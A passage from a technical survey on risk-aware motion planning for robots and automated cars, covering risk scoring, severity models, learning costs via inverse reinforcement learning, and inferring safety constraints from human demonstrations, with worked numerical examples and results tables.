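These figures are risk scores, not collision probabilities. At a distance d from an obstacle, the planner gives the rover a score of exp(−d²/2σ²), where the user chooses σ. At a distance of σ, the score is 0.61, but if the obstacle's edge had a Gaussian position error with standard deviation σ, it would have a 16% chance of reaching the rover. The planner also combines the scores along the path as if they were independent, so the same path gets a higher score when more points are used. The ranking of the three plans is believable, but the reported risk reduction of about 97% does not mean 97% fewer collisions. Kelkar and colleagues also ran the planner on a real rover, which followed its path with a typical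 error of 6 cm.

### Severity on the road

For cars, speed and the point of impact matter more than how far two outlines overlap. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the expected severity of a collision. The method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles, for example one each for the front, middle and rear. Each pair of circles, one from each vehicle, has its own severity function, based on the two speeds and the angle between the vehicles. With three circles per vehicle, someone has to supply nine functions. When several pairs overlap, the method averages their severities.

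The method then multiplies each possible collision's severity by its probability density and adds up the results. If the severity is always 1, the total is the collision probability. The example implementation bases severity on kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. If severity is proportional to that energy and all else is equal, a 1% chance of a collision at 25 km/h carries the same risk as a 0.25% chance at 50 km/h. A chance constraint limits only the probability, and by that measure the first is four times as bad.

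Tolksdorf and colleagues report that the calculation is fast enough for planning while driving. The circles extend slightly beyond the real outline of each vehicle, so the method overestimates the probability of a collision. The method does not guarantee that the severity functions are right, and kinetic energy alone isn't enough to tell whether the person hit was in a lorry or on a bicycle. An expected value can also hide rare disasters, since a 0.01% chance of harm 100 counts the same as a 1% chance of harm 1. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* therefore solves a different problem from CVaR, and a planner could use its severity functions with either expected value or CVaR.

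People have to make similar judgements about traffic rules, since crossing a lane marking is less serious than hitting a cyclist. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) combines formal driving rules with a risk model that accounts for when a violation happens and how severe it is.

### Experts who score candidate paths

Many driving systems rank paths more directly. A *propose-and-score* planner generates candidate trajectories, perhaps with a neural network, and a separate program scores each one and picks the best. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) describes this arrangement as common in autonomous driving. In its version, each candidate covers the next four seconds, and the score depends on factors such as the time to a possible collision, the distance from the kerb and passenger comfort.

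Small changes to scoring rules written by experts can alter the car's behaviour. Suppose one candidate covers 40 m in four seconds and brakes at up to 3 m/s², while another covers 34 m and brakes at up to 1 m/s². If the score is the distance covered minus 2 points for each m/s² of braking, the first wins by 34 to 32. If the penalty is 4 points, the second wins by 30 to 28. Both candidates may be equally safe, but the size of the penalty decides whether the passengers get a quicker or a smoother ride.

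Xiong and colleagues identify two difficulties with writing such rules by hand. First, the rules depend on each other. For example, a driver should normally obey the speed limit but may have a reason to exceed it briefly while overtaking. Second, the thresholds for a safe time gap or comfortable acceleration need careful tuning, because a cautious value for one threshold can make the car slow or jerky. Xiong and colleagues propose learning both the rules and their thresholds from recorded driving.

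This kind of score need not include a chance constraint. A low mark for coming too close to another car works like a collision penalty, so a large enough gain in progress can outweigh it. A designer can prevent this by discarding unsafe candidates first, as Serfling and colleagues do. The scores then serve the same purpose as the travel times of paths A and B.

### Who complains, and about what?

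The complaint that planners depend on hand-designed constraints and expert ranking combines several narrower ones. Xiong and colleagues come closest to the part about ranking when they write that "manually crafting these scoring rules presents significant challenges", but they mean rules for scoring candidate trajectories, not risk bounds. Their survey of related work divides scoring methods into hand-written rules, which people can understand but which don't adapt to data, and learned models, which adapt but are often hard to interpret. It does not discuss chance constraints.

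Li, DeCastro and colleagues write in *Learning A Risk-Aware Trajectory Planner From Demonstrations Using Logic Monitor* (2022) that "defining the right set of risk metrics can be difficult," and propose learning the parameters of a logical risk measure from demonstrations. *Learning an interpretable logic monitor for risk-aware and socially-compliant trajectory planning* (2025) gives a related motivation, that people manage risk by paying attention to the details of the particular task. Tolksdorf and colleagues make almost the opposite objection. They criticise risk models fitted to data because it is unclear whether such models work beyond the situations in the data.

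Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2020) argue in *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning* that existing planners account only for the risk of hitting obstacles. They say these planners use either ad hoc risk functions, which model risk poorly, or chance constraints, which they consider conservative. They propose a formal definition of risk based on logic and probability rather than a cost learned from people. Majumdar and Pavone object instead that a chance constraint doesn't account for how bad the outcomes beyond its threshold are.

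In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, Enwerem and colleagues describe earlier work on chance constraints as replacing hard limits with limits on probability. They do not object that people have to write those limits by hand, and they set the force and clearance thresholds of their own planner by hand too.

A better ranking of candidate paths could change which one the robot prefers, but it does not correct a map that omits a cabinet or a risk bound δ set at 5% where 0.1% was needed. Replacing the unsafe set or the risk bound requires a method that infers limits, not only preferences.

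## Can the cost be learned from demonstrations?

A good driver probably can't say how many seconds of delay would be as bad as a collision, but it may be possible to infer the answer from how they drive. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the cost function under which recorded behaviour is nearly optimal. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a cost and finds a trajectory. In the simplest version, a person lists the features that might matter, and an algorithm works out a weight for each.

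### Fitting weights to choices

Let φ(τ) be the list of features of a trajectory τ, such as its duration, its clearance from obstacles and its *jerk*, the rate at which the acceleration changes. Let w be the list of weights. The cost w·φ(τ) is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. People don't drive the same way every time, so the method also needs a model of how they choose. *Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that

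P(τ) = exp(−w·φ(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(−w·φ) over all the trajectories the person could have taken. Equally costly trajectories are equally probable, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, this one is the most random of them, so it makes no further assumptions about the driver.

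The algorithm finds the weights by repeated correction:

1. Compute the average of each feature over the demonstrations.
2. Choose some trial weights.
3. Compute the average of each feature that the formula predicts with those weights.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that is too high in the predictions, and lower the weight of any that is too low.
5. Return to step 3, and stop when the predicted and demonstrated averages match.

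Each correction makes the demonstrations more probable under the model if it is small enough. For each weight, the slope of the log-probability per demonstration is the predicted average minus the demonstrated average.

Suppose people face the two paths from the previous section, A (60 s, 0.9% risk) and B (78 s, 0.01% risk), and choose B nine times in ten. Their average time is 76.2 s and their average risk is 0.099%. With both weights at zero, the model gives each path a probability of 50%, so its averages are 69 s and 0.455%. The algorithm therefore raises the weight on risk and lowers the weight on time until the model gives B a probability of 90%.

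### Many weights fit the same choices

Under the formula, B is nine times as probable as A when

0.0089 · w_risk = 2.197 + 18 · w_time

where 2.197 is the natural logarithm of 9. This is one equation with two unknowns. If w_time is 0.1, w_risk must be 449, and a collision is worth 449/0.1, or about 4,500 s (75 minutes). If w_time is 0.01, w_risk must be 267, and a collision is worth about 26,700 s (more than seven hours). Both pairs of weights reproduce the choices perfectly. With a positive weight on time, the choices show only that a collision is worth more than the break-even price of about 2,020 s.

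The learned weights then depend on details of the algorithm. If it starts from zero and may use negative weights, it ends with a time weight of −0.12, which rewards longer trips, and almost no weight on risk. This happens because times in seconds are much larger numbers than risks, so the time weight changes much faster. If the algorithm instead looks for the smallest non-negative weights that fit, it gives time no weight, so any delay would be acceptable to avoid a tiny risk.

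*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls learning a reward from demonstrations inherently ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same optimal behaviour. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) names this ambiguity as the main issue with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 feature-based method. The maximum-entropy version, which papers on driving often credit with removing the ambiguity, gives each trajectory a single probability. However, it gives a single set of weights only if the features vary independently across the available trajectories. If there are only two paths, time and risk always change together, so more than one set of weights fits the demonstrations.

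More varied choices help to tell the two pairs of weights apart. Suppose the same people also choose between A and a detour that takes 120 s and has a 0.01% risk. The first pair predicts that 12% of them will take the detour, and the second predicts 86%, so a few dozen observations would be enough to distinguish them. But the inferred weights also depend on what people believe about the risks. If they think A has a 9% risk and the algorithm uses the true 0.9%, the algorithm overstates the weight they give to a collision about tenfold.

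### Tuning a car's planner from human driving

In *Driving with Style*, Volkswagen researchers Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) tried the method on a prototype car. They wanted to replace the manual tuning of the planner's reward, a weighted sum of twelve features. Seven described the car's motion, including its acceleration, jerk and difference from a target speed. Others described its surroundings, such as the distance to the lane centre and the kerb. The planner used a graphics card to generate about 4,000 candidate plans in each cycle, then picked the highest-reward plan that met a separate set of constraints.

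The candidates also made Z(w) manageable. No computer can sum over every possible trajectory, so the algorithm summed over the 4,000 that the planner had generated. The human's path was not among them, so the algorithm used the nearest candidates instead. The researchers recorded their data in static surroundings and switched off object recognition, so the experiment does not show how to behave around other traffic.

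They learned separate weights for straight and curvy roads, starting once from random values and once from expert-tuned values. On test roads, they measured the distance between the planner's chosen path and a human's. Learning reduced the average distance by 73% on the straight road and 43% on the curvy one when it started from random weights, and by 22% and 4% when it started from the expert's.

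Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the learned rewards exceed expert tuning. The comparison supports this on straight roads but hardly on curves, and it is biased towards learning in two ways. The expert had tuned one set of weights for driving in general, while each learned set was specialised for one type of road. The test also measured closeness to a human's path, which is almost what the training optimised. Passengers might still prefer the expert's version. The evidence that learning saves labour is more convincing, since training from random weights needed no expert tuning beyond the choice of features.

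A single set of weights also doesn't suit every road, because drivers keep to the lane centre on a straight and drift away from it in a bend. In *Driving Style Encoder*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict the weights for the next planning cycle from the current candidates. The network did better than a method that sorts the demonstrations into groups and learns one set of weights for each, and about as well as weights fitted to a situation known in advance.

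### What people still supply

Later planners replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner from the self-driving car company Motional. Its scoring network has about 88,700 adjustable parameters and was trained on data drawn from 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. The network can capture much subtler preferences than twelve weights, but it still relies on six hand-designed input features.

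Even with the same human driving, the collision rate in simulation depended on how engineers prepared the data. Removing the time to a possible collision from those features and retraining the network raised the rate from 0.001 to 0.055. Engineers also decide how to match the human's path to a candidate. The standard version discards possibly unsafe candidates before it picks the nearest one as the demonstration. Without that step, the collision rate was 0.036.

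*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) uses a network trained on camera images, instead of a list of features, to estimate the cost of each trajectory the car could physically follow. Expert drivers almost never crash, so their driving contains little information about how bad a crash is, and the training adds labels for collisions and for leaving the road. Each sampled trajectory must cost more than the expert's by a margin that grows with the distance between them and rises sharply if the sampled one collides or leaves the road. In the paper's comparison, the planner had a lower collision rate than most planners that predict the car's path directly. That result doesn't show what demonstrations alone can teach, because people also specified which outcomes were unsafe.

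Demonstrations can lack ordinary situations as well as crashes. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) fitted a weighted sum to 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people, who talked while riding side by side in powered chairs. The drivers were almost always at cruising speed, so the algorithm would have learned almost nothing about the cost of standing still from randomly chosen moments. The researchers therefore took a quarter of their 900 training examples from moments below 0.6 m/s.

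In simulation, the resulting planner kept a formation suitable for conversation 81% to 92% of the time in a clear aisle, depending on the direction of travel, compared with 53% to 56% for the drivers. The drivers alternated between two formations, while the planner kept to one, probably partly because the model allows for variation in people's choices but a planner picks the best option every time. In the two-path example, a model that matches people who choose B nine times in ten produces a robot that always chooses B. That may be an improvement, but the robot's average time and risk no longer match the demonstrations.

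### A price on collisions does not limit their probability

The maximum-entropy formula gives the probability that a person would choose a trajectory, not the probability that the trajectory ends in a collision. If collision risk is one of the features, someone still has to supply the uncertainty model the planner uses to compute it.

A learned weight on risk then has the same limitation as the collision penalties described at the start, so even a perfect estimate of people's preferences would not keep risk below a bound such as 1%. If a collision counts as 4,500 s, the robot will accept an extra percentage point of risk to save more than 45 s. At 26,700 s, it will do so only to save more than 267 s.

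### Removing one tile from a map

A learned cost can also fail when the surroundings change slightly. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent on a grid of coloured tiles has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. The paper uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward with three features: whether a tile is lava, whether it is a charger, and whether the agent is wet. A reward's weight is multiplied by 0.69 for each step into the future.

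On the original map, an agent that maximises this reward avoids the lava and recharges. The researchers then removed one charging tile from the top left and kept the reward the same. A safe route to another charger still existed, but the route with the highest reward now went through the lava.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose reaching a charger earns 10 and touching lava carries a penalty of 2. A charger three safe steps away is worth 10 × 0.69³ = 3.3 after discounting. If that charger is removed, the agent can reach another in ten safe steps, worth 0.24, or in five steps with lava on the third, worth 1.56 − 0.66 = 0.90, so it crosses the lava. With a penalty of 5, the crossing would be worth −0.08 and the agent would go around. On the original map, the agent goes to the nearby charger with either penalty, so good behaviour there doesn't show that the penalty is large enough.

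Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that a different discount factor could prevent the failure, but someone would have to find it, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. They also warn about adding rewards learned for separate tasks, because the resulting behaviour depends on the rewards' relative scales. Their example shows that a reward can produce the right behaviour on one map without containing the rule "never touch lava". But it is one small grid built to illustrate a problem, so we can't use it to estimate how often learned costs fail on real roads.

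### Learned rankings inside fixed limits

A planner can avoid the lava problem by banning the lava tiles and using the learned reward only to choose among the routes that remain. In the two-path example, the risk bound would still determine whether A is allowed, whatever the learned weights. If the weights are wrong, the robot's motion may be slow or uncomfortable, but its plan still meets the bound.

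A chance-constrained planner needs little change to use a learned cost, which replaces J. If every feature is convex and no weight is negative, the risk-allocation problem with fixed sides stays convex. A neural network's score usually isn't convex, so it would suit a propose-and-score planner that first discards candidates whose risk exceeds the bound.

DriveIRL already has this structure, although its safety check doesn't compute a probability. The check assumes that the car follows a candidate plan for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s². If the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 m, the planner discards the candidate. In 3,000 simulated scenarios, adding this filter lowered the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001, a difference of a handful of cases. It also lowered the tailgating rate from 0.017 to 0.006, while comfort and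 progress scores fell slightly.

Road tests give stronger evidence. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared four Motional planners on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver ready to take over. One planner uses *Monte Carlo tree search* with a hand-written cost. The search simulates sequences of small changes in acceleration and explores the promising ones further. The second planner, TreeIRL, uses a network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving to choose among up to 100 trajectories from that search. The other two are DriveIRL with and without its safety filter.

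| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per report of slow driving | Miles per report of harsh braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score alone (DriveIRL) | 64.3 | 1.43 | 5.85 | 4.95 |
| Learned score with safety filter | 87.9 | 6.76 | 2.84 | 3.66 |
| Search with hand-written cost | 115.8 | 7.68 | none reported | 6.09 |
| Search, then learned score (TreeIRL) | 268.4 | 17.89 | 134.2 | 8.95 |

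Two of the comparisons are close to like for like. In the first, adding the safety filter to the same learned score reduced takeovers by a factor of nearly five, but the car drove too slowly and braked harshly more often. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the filter sometimes leaves too few good candidates. In the second, adding a learned score to the hand-written search reduced takeovers by a factor of 2.3 and also reduced harsh braking. A ranking learned from people can therefore improve on an expert's cost once something else has removed most of the bad options.

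The size of the second improvement is uncertain. The search and TreeIRL had about 15 takeovers each, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 4.8. Safety drivers also took over when they felt unsafe, and in later simulations many of those moments did not lead to a collision. The four planners differed much less in simulation. Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as close to two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL, but by total safety takeovers it was about 12 times as good. All four planners also only followed a lane and controlled their speed.

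TreeIRL doesn't have a fixed safety constraint either. Its search uses a weighted sum that penalises collisions heavily but doesn't forbid them, with a weight of 10 for a collision and 0.1 for keeping to the speed limit. Abouelazm and colleagues propose a repair that also stops short of forbidding unsafe plans. In their proposal, an outside monitor of traffic rules can raise the learned cost of an unsafe moment to its maximum. But the planner normally averages the cost over the whole trajectory, so one unsafe moment out of six adds at most a sixth of the full range, and the planner could still choose that trajectory if its cost is otherwise low.

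In Morales and Ferreri's method, the learned cost cannot override the safety check. A vehicle carries out a move only if it could still brake in time afterwards, measured from its whole body. In 48 simulated runs, half of them among newly generated obstacles, neither vehicle entered a wall or a cone. Every run used the check, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

None of these planners puts a numerical bound on the probability of failure. Their results support using a learned ranking with a separate safety check, but none of the experiments tested a learned cost together with a chance constraint.

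The fixed limits also have to be the right ones. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) trained a neural network to drive a simulated toy car by imitating an expert controller. The network chose the car's actions directly instead of learning a cost. With a limit on acceleration but none on danger to pedestrians, the car stayed within the limit but hit more pedestrians than the expert did, because it could not brake hard enough. When training added a limit on danger to pedestrians and treated both limits as equally important, the car broke each one less often than the expert did, but still broke both.

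## Can the constraints be learned from demonstrations?

A robot's map may leave out a wet floor, a fragile rug or the distance a customer would like it to keep. People take these into account without being asked, so their trajectories are evidence of where the robot must not go. Several methods infer an unsafe set from such trajectories, but they all need assumptions about what the people were trying to achieve, and often more than one unsafe set fits the same trajectories.

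### What a detour reveals

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that a demonstrator takes the lowest-cost safe trajectory, so every trajectory with a lower cost must be unsafe. If a lower-cost trajectory obeys all the constraints that the robot knows about, at least one of its states must violate a constraint that the robot doesn't know about.

For example, suppose a person steers a robot over a floor divided into 1 m squares. The robot can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, and the cost is the length of the path. The person steers it diagonally around an empty-looking square and diagonally back, a path of 2.83 m. Going straight through the square would have reached the same place in 2 m, so the square must be unsafe.

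A shortcut is less informative when it crosses more squares that the person did not visit. If it crosses ten, we learn only that at least one of them is unsafe. That rules out one in 1,024 of the possible maps, whereas a shortcut with only one such square rules out half. The method therefore also looks for shortcuts that replace only a short segment of the demonstration.

It finds cheaper trajectories by *hit-and-run sampling*:

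1. Start with a trajectory that costs less than the demonstration and obeys the known constraints, which are the dynamics, the input limits, the start and the goal.
2. Pick a random direction, meaning a random combination of changes to the states and inputs.
3. Move a random distance in that direction, staying below the demonstration's cost and within the known constraints.
4. Record the new trajectory and return to step 2.

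An integer program then looks for a map that explains all the trajectories. It has a variable Oᵢ for each square i, equal to 1 if the square is unsafe and 0 if it is safe:

Σ Oᵢ = 0 over the squares of each demonstration

Σ Oᵢ ≥ 1 over the squares of each cheaper trajectory

Many maps may satisfy these conditions. To check whether a square must be unsafe, the program sets that square's variable to 0 (safe) and solves the problem again. If there is no solution, the square is unsafe in every map that fits the data.

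Chou and colleagues illustrate this on a grid of 25 squares with a U-shaped unsafe region. Each square is either safe or unsafe, so about 33.5 million maps are possible at first. Four demonstrations alone reduce these to 256, and adding the lower-cost trajectories reduces them to three. These three maps differ only in two squares, at least one of which is unsafe. More demonstrations would not help, because no lower-cost path passes through just one of the two.

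The interior of a large obstacle also can't be learned this way, because any path to the middle of a cabinet first enters its outer part, which already makes the path unsafe. If the robot moves at most half a metre per step, demonstrations can prove only that the outermost half metre of the cabinet is unsafe. Even that layer can have gaps when the cost is path length, since squares along a long straight side stay uncertain if no shortcut enters just one of them.

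Under the method's assumptions, every square it marks as certainly unsafe is unsafe. But a robot needs a guarantee that the squares it enters are safe, and on this grid only the squares that people visited have one. A preference for smooth shapes can help label the remaining squares, and it improved the maps in the experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that those labels are correct.

People are also not perfect optimisers. In a test with human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was more than 10% below the demonstration's. Between that threshold and the demonstration's cost, the assumed probability of being unsafe fell steadily to zero. This test had the largest map errors in the paper. The 10% threshold is itself chosen by hand, and if a driver wanders 15% further than necessary, the method will mark safe ground as unsafe.

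### Fitting the cost and the constraint together

Inferring constraints from a person's detours requires knowing the cost function, but learning the cost function requires knowing which trajectories the constraints allowed.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, fit both at once using the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*, which an optimal trajectory must normally satisfy. Let c be the cost, and write the unknown constraint as g(x) ≤ 0, so that g is zero on the boundary of the unsafe set. Leaving out the known constraints, which add similar terms, the conditions are

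∇c + λ∇g = 0,  λ ≥ 0,  λ · g = 0

Here ∇c is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, ∇g points into the unsafe set, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier, like the one on risk in the Mars landing. The last condition means that λ can be positive only where the trajectory touches the boundary. A shortest path, like a string pulled tight around furniture, bends only where something is in the way, and the bend shows which way the surface faces.

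The user supplies a general form for the constraint, such as a box with unknown edges, and a cost with unknown weights. A mixed-integer program then searches for edges, weights and multipliers that satisfy the optimality conditions for every demonstration. If the demonstrations are only roughly optimal, the program instead minimises the total error in meeting those conditions, but the guarantees about safe and unsafe states no longer hold.

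These conditions require only that no small change would improve the trajectory. Someone who walks around the left of a cabinet when the right would have been slightly shorter still satisfies them. Because the conditions are weaker, less can be inferred about the constraints from the demonstrations. In one example, a wall of zero thickness could explain paths that would have implied a solid obstacle if they had been the best possible overall.

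Chou and colleagues tried the method on a simulated seven-joint robot bartender. It had to infer 15 numbers from five human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. These numbers included the edges of the bar and cabinet, how far a drink could tilt, and the bounds of a region near the customer where the arm's movements might seem aggressive. The fit took 17 seconds, and each later check of whether a point or region was certainly safe or unsafe took 12 to 16 seconds.

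### Forbidden or only expensive?

Suppose people always walk 1 m further to avoid a rug. The rug may be forbidden, or crossing it may feel worse than walking another metre. The KKT conditions fit both explanations, because an extra cost whose gradient equals λ∇g where people touch the edge of the rug would satisfy them just as well as a constraint.

Observing longer detours helps distinguish a ban from a penalty. If people still avoid the rug when the detour is 50 m, avoiding it must be worth at least 50 m of extra walking to them. If someone crosses it to save 60 m, it was never forbidden. But observing more detours can only raise the minimum penalty that fits the behaviour, and a high enough penalty always explains the detours as well as a ban does. The difference matters because a planner that learned a penalty instead of a ban would cross the rug if the detour were long enough.

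To learn a ban, the user therefore has to rule out costs that could explain the behaviour without one. Chou and colleagues compare two families of costs on the same demonstrations. The first has two weights, which may be negative, so the demonstrators might have wanted the longest path instead of the shortest. That would explain their detours without an obstacle, so the method learns nothing about the obstacle. The second family has 20 weights, all positive, so every cost in it penalises distance, and the method recovers the obstacle exactly.

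### Planning with an uncertain constraint

When several constraints fit the demonstrations, a planner can try to satisfy all of them, but a plan that does so may not exist. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, instead assign a probability to each possible constraint. They start with a prior distribution, discard every constraint under which the demonstrations would not be locally optimal, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The planner then uses this distribution in a chance constraint, and the robot updates the distribution with what it observes as it moves.

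Suppose the demonstrations show only that the far edge of a box lies between 3 m and 5 m, and the prior makes every position in that range equally probable. A path at 4.9 m then has a 95% probability of missing the box. If the prior had ruled out edges beyond 4 m, a path at 3.95 m would have the same probability. The choice of prior therefore moves the path by almost a metre, and the demonstrations cannot be used to tell which prior is right.

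That method assumes that simple shapes such as boxes make up the unsafe set. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, remove this assumption by using a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. At any list of points, the possible values of g follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and nearby points have similar values. The method has three steps:

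1. At each time step of a demonstration, a linear program tries to satisfy the KKT conditions without the unknown constraint. If it can't, the trajectory must be touching the boundary, so g = 0 there.
2. Further programs find the direction of ∇g at those points and discard any point where more than one direction fits.
3. Training fits the Gaussian process to the remaining points and directions, with a penalty if it makes demonstrated states look unsafe.

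The planner is a version of the random tree described earlier. Before it adds a state, it takes all K states on the path from the start and requires

Pr( g(x₁) ≤ 0 and … and g(x_K) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The planner evaluates this joint chance constraint numerically instead of adding up separate risks, so it avoids the double counting that Boole's inequality introduces when neighbouring states are unsafe together. The calculation took 20% to 50% of the planning time.

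The experiments were simulations with known costs and dynamics. In one, a car on hilly ground had to stay below a certain height without a map of the hills. The table gives the percentage of states that the learned constraint misclassified, first using its average and then adding a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, which corresponds to a 1% risk at a single point. The last column shows results for the 2020 method that fits boxes.

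| Task | Demonstrations | Wrongly safe, average | Wrongly unsafe, average | Wrongly safe, with margin | Wrongly unsafe, with margin | Wrongly safe, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a cup | 4 | 0.004% | 0.02% | 0% | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Car on hills | 9 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 66% | 5.9% |
| Quadrotor, two boxes | 24 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.14% | 87% | 0% |
| Quadrotor, tree | 25 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0% | 38% | 14.9% |
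| Three-joint arm | 50 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.003% | 73% | 17.2% |

The averages are accurate given so few demonstrations, and most of the errors lie inside obstacles, where nobody could collect data. The margin nearly eliminates the dangerous errors but rules out most of the space in three of the five tasks. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may stay unnecessarily close to the demonstrated paths. The box method did better only when it was given the number of boxes, two, in advance.

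With δ = 10%, the planner took an average of 3 minutes for the car, 2 minutes for the arm and 90 seconds for the quadrotor near the tree. The paper reports that five plans for the car and six for the quadrotor all satisfied the true constraint. Even if each plan had an independent 10% chance of failure, all eleven would succeed 31% of the time, so this result can't confirm the bound.

### What does the 10% refer to?

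In earlier sections, a 10% risk meant that about ten trips in a hundred would fail. Here the robot's motion is exact, and the probability comes from uncertainty about the constraint. The tree doesn't move between trips, so if a plan passes through a branch that the Gaussian process missed, the quadrotor will hit it every time.

The guarantee means that if someone repeatedly drew a new constraint from the fitted Gaussian process and planned a path for each one in this way, at most 10% of the plans would be unsafe. It holds only if the true constraint behaves like a draw from that process, the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal, and the cost and dynamics are right. Testing it would take many environments, but the five car plans all used the same hills.

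A real robot also has motion errors. Suppose the learned constraint has a 10% chance of being wrong along the path, and motion errors add a 1% chance of failure per trip when the constraint is right. By Boole's inequality, the first trip fails with a probability of at most 11%. Each repeat of the trip adds motion risk, while the 10% does not grow. But if one company gives the same learned constraint to a thousand robots, there is a 10% chance that all of them have the same fault.

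### Learning constraints by trial and error

The methods so far need equations for the robot's dynamics. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* replaces them with a simulator or trials in the real environment. The algorithm guesses a constraint and trains a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, to earn as much reward as possible within it. It then tightens the constraint wherever the policy goes but the experts don't, and trains the policy again. This uses the same argument from detours, with the policy searching for the higher-reward trajectories. The repeated training is slow, and outside a simulator the robot may do something dangerous while it explores.

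Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, present SafeQIL, which does not use an explicit constraint. A classifier estimates how closely a state resembles the demonstrated ones, and training lowers the value of actions in unfamiliar states. For each of four simulated tasks, they recorded 40 human demonstrations with no violations. The table compares SafeQIL's average results with those of ordinary reinforcement learning, which ignores safety, and VICRL, an earlier method that infers a distribution over constraints. The cost is the sum of violations in an episode.

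| Task | Cost, safety ignored | Cost, VICRL | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, VICRL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49.2 | 63.0 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within limits | 392.2 | 5.5 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 34.7 | 70.1 | −14.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 55.8 | 57.2 | −9.1 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task, but all the learned policies still violated constraints, although none of the demonstrations did. On three tasks, it was both less safe and less successful than the human demonstrators. The results also varied widely between the three training runs. On the button task, SafeQIL's cost had a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 73.

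*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents CF-KKT, a method for learning constraints without making a robot try unsafe behaviour. CF-KKT first learns a model of the robot's motion from safe demonstrations. It then randomly changes short stretches of the expert's inputs and simulates the results in that model. If a changed version has a higher predicted reward than the original, including an estimate of what would follow, the method treats it as probably unsafe. A neural network learns the constraint from these simulated trajectories and from KKT conditions on the demonstrations.

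In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions (the area both cover divided by the area either covers). CF-KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, a method that also trains on possibly unsafe data. For every method, they labelled the highest-scoring 15% of the maze as unsafe, so the network did not have to determine the region's size. A planner using CF-KKT's maps spent 4% to 9% of its time steps in violation, compared with 14% to 21% using ICSDICE's maps. Even with the true map, the planner spent up to 6% of its time steps in violation because the controller cut corners.

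On five simulated walking and running robots, Zhang and colleagues' method led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps in 1,000. The team also tested a simpler case in which only the position of a boundary was unknown. From a single demonstration, they estimated the boundary at −2.98, when its true position was −3.0. For another robot they estimated −2.05 instead of −3.0, apparently because its demonstration was further from optimal. That error is on the safe side, while ICSDICE's estimate of −3.99 would let the robot cross the boundary.

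CF-KKT depends on its learned model being accurate outside the demonstrations. If the model overestimates the reward for a harmless change, the network learns to forbid that change. CF-KKT also needs a known reward, so it does not resolve whether experts avoided an action because it was forbidden or because it had a low reward. It also gives no bound on the probability of a violation.

### Can δ be learned too?

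In the Gaussian process planner, the user still chooses δ. One way to learn it would be to count how often people fail. If n independent demonstrations contain no failure, the 95% upper limit p on the failure rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A 1% limit therefore requires 299 demonstrations, the same number of samples a planner needs for that bound. A limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000 demonstrations, or 2,500 hours of recording at five minutes each. The 40 demonstrations per task that Papadopoulos and Vouros collected would support a limit of about 7%. A single failure raises the number needed for a 1% limit to about 470.

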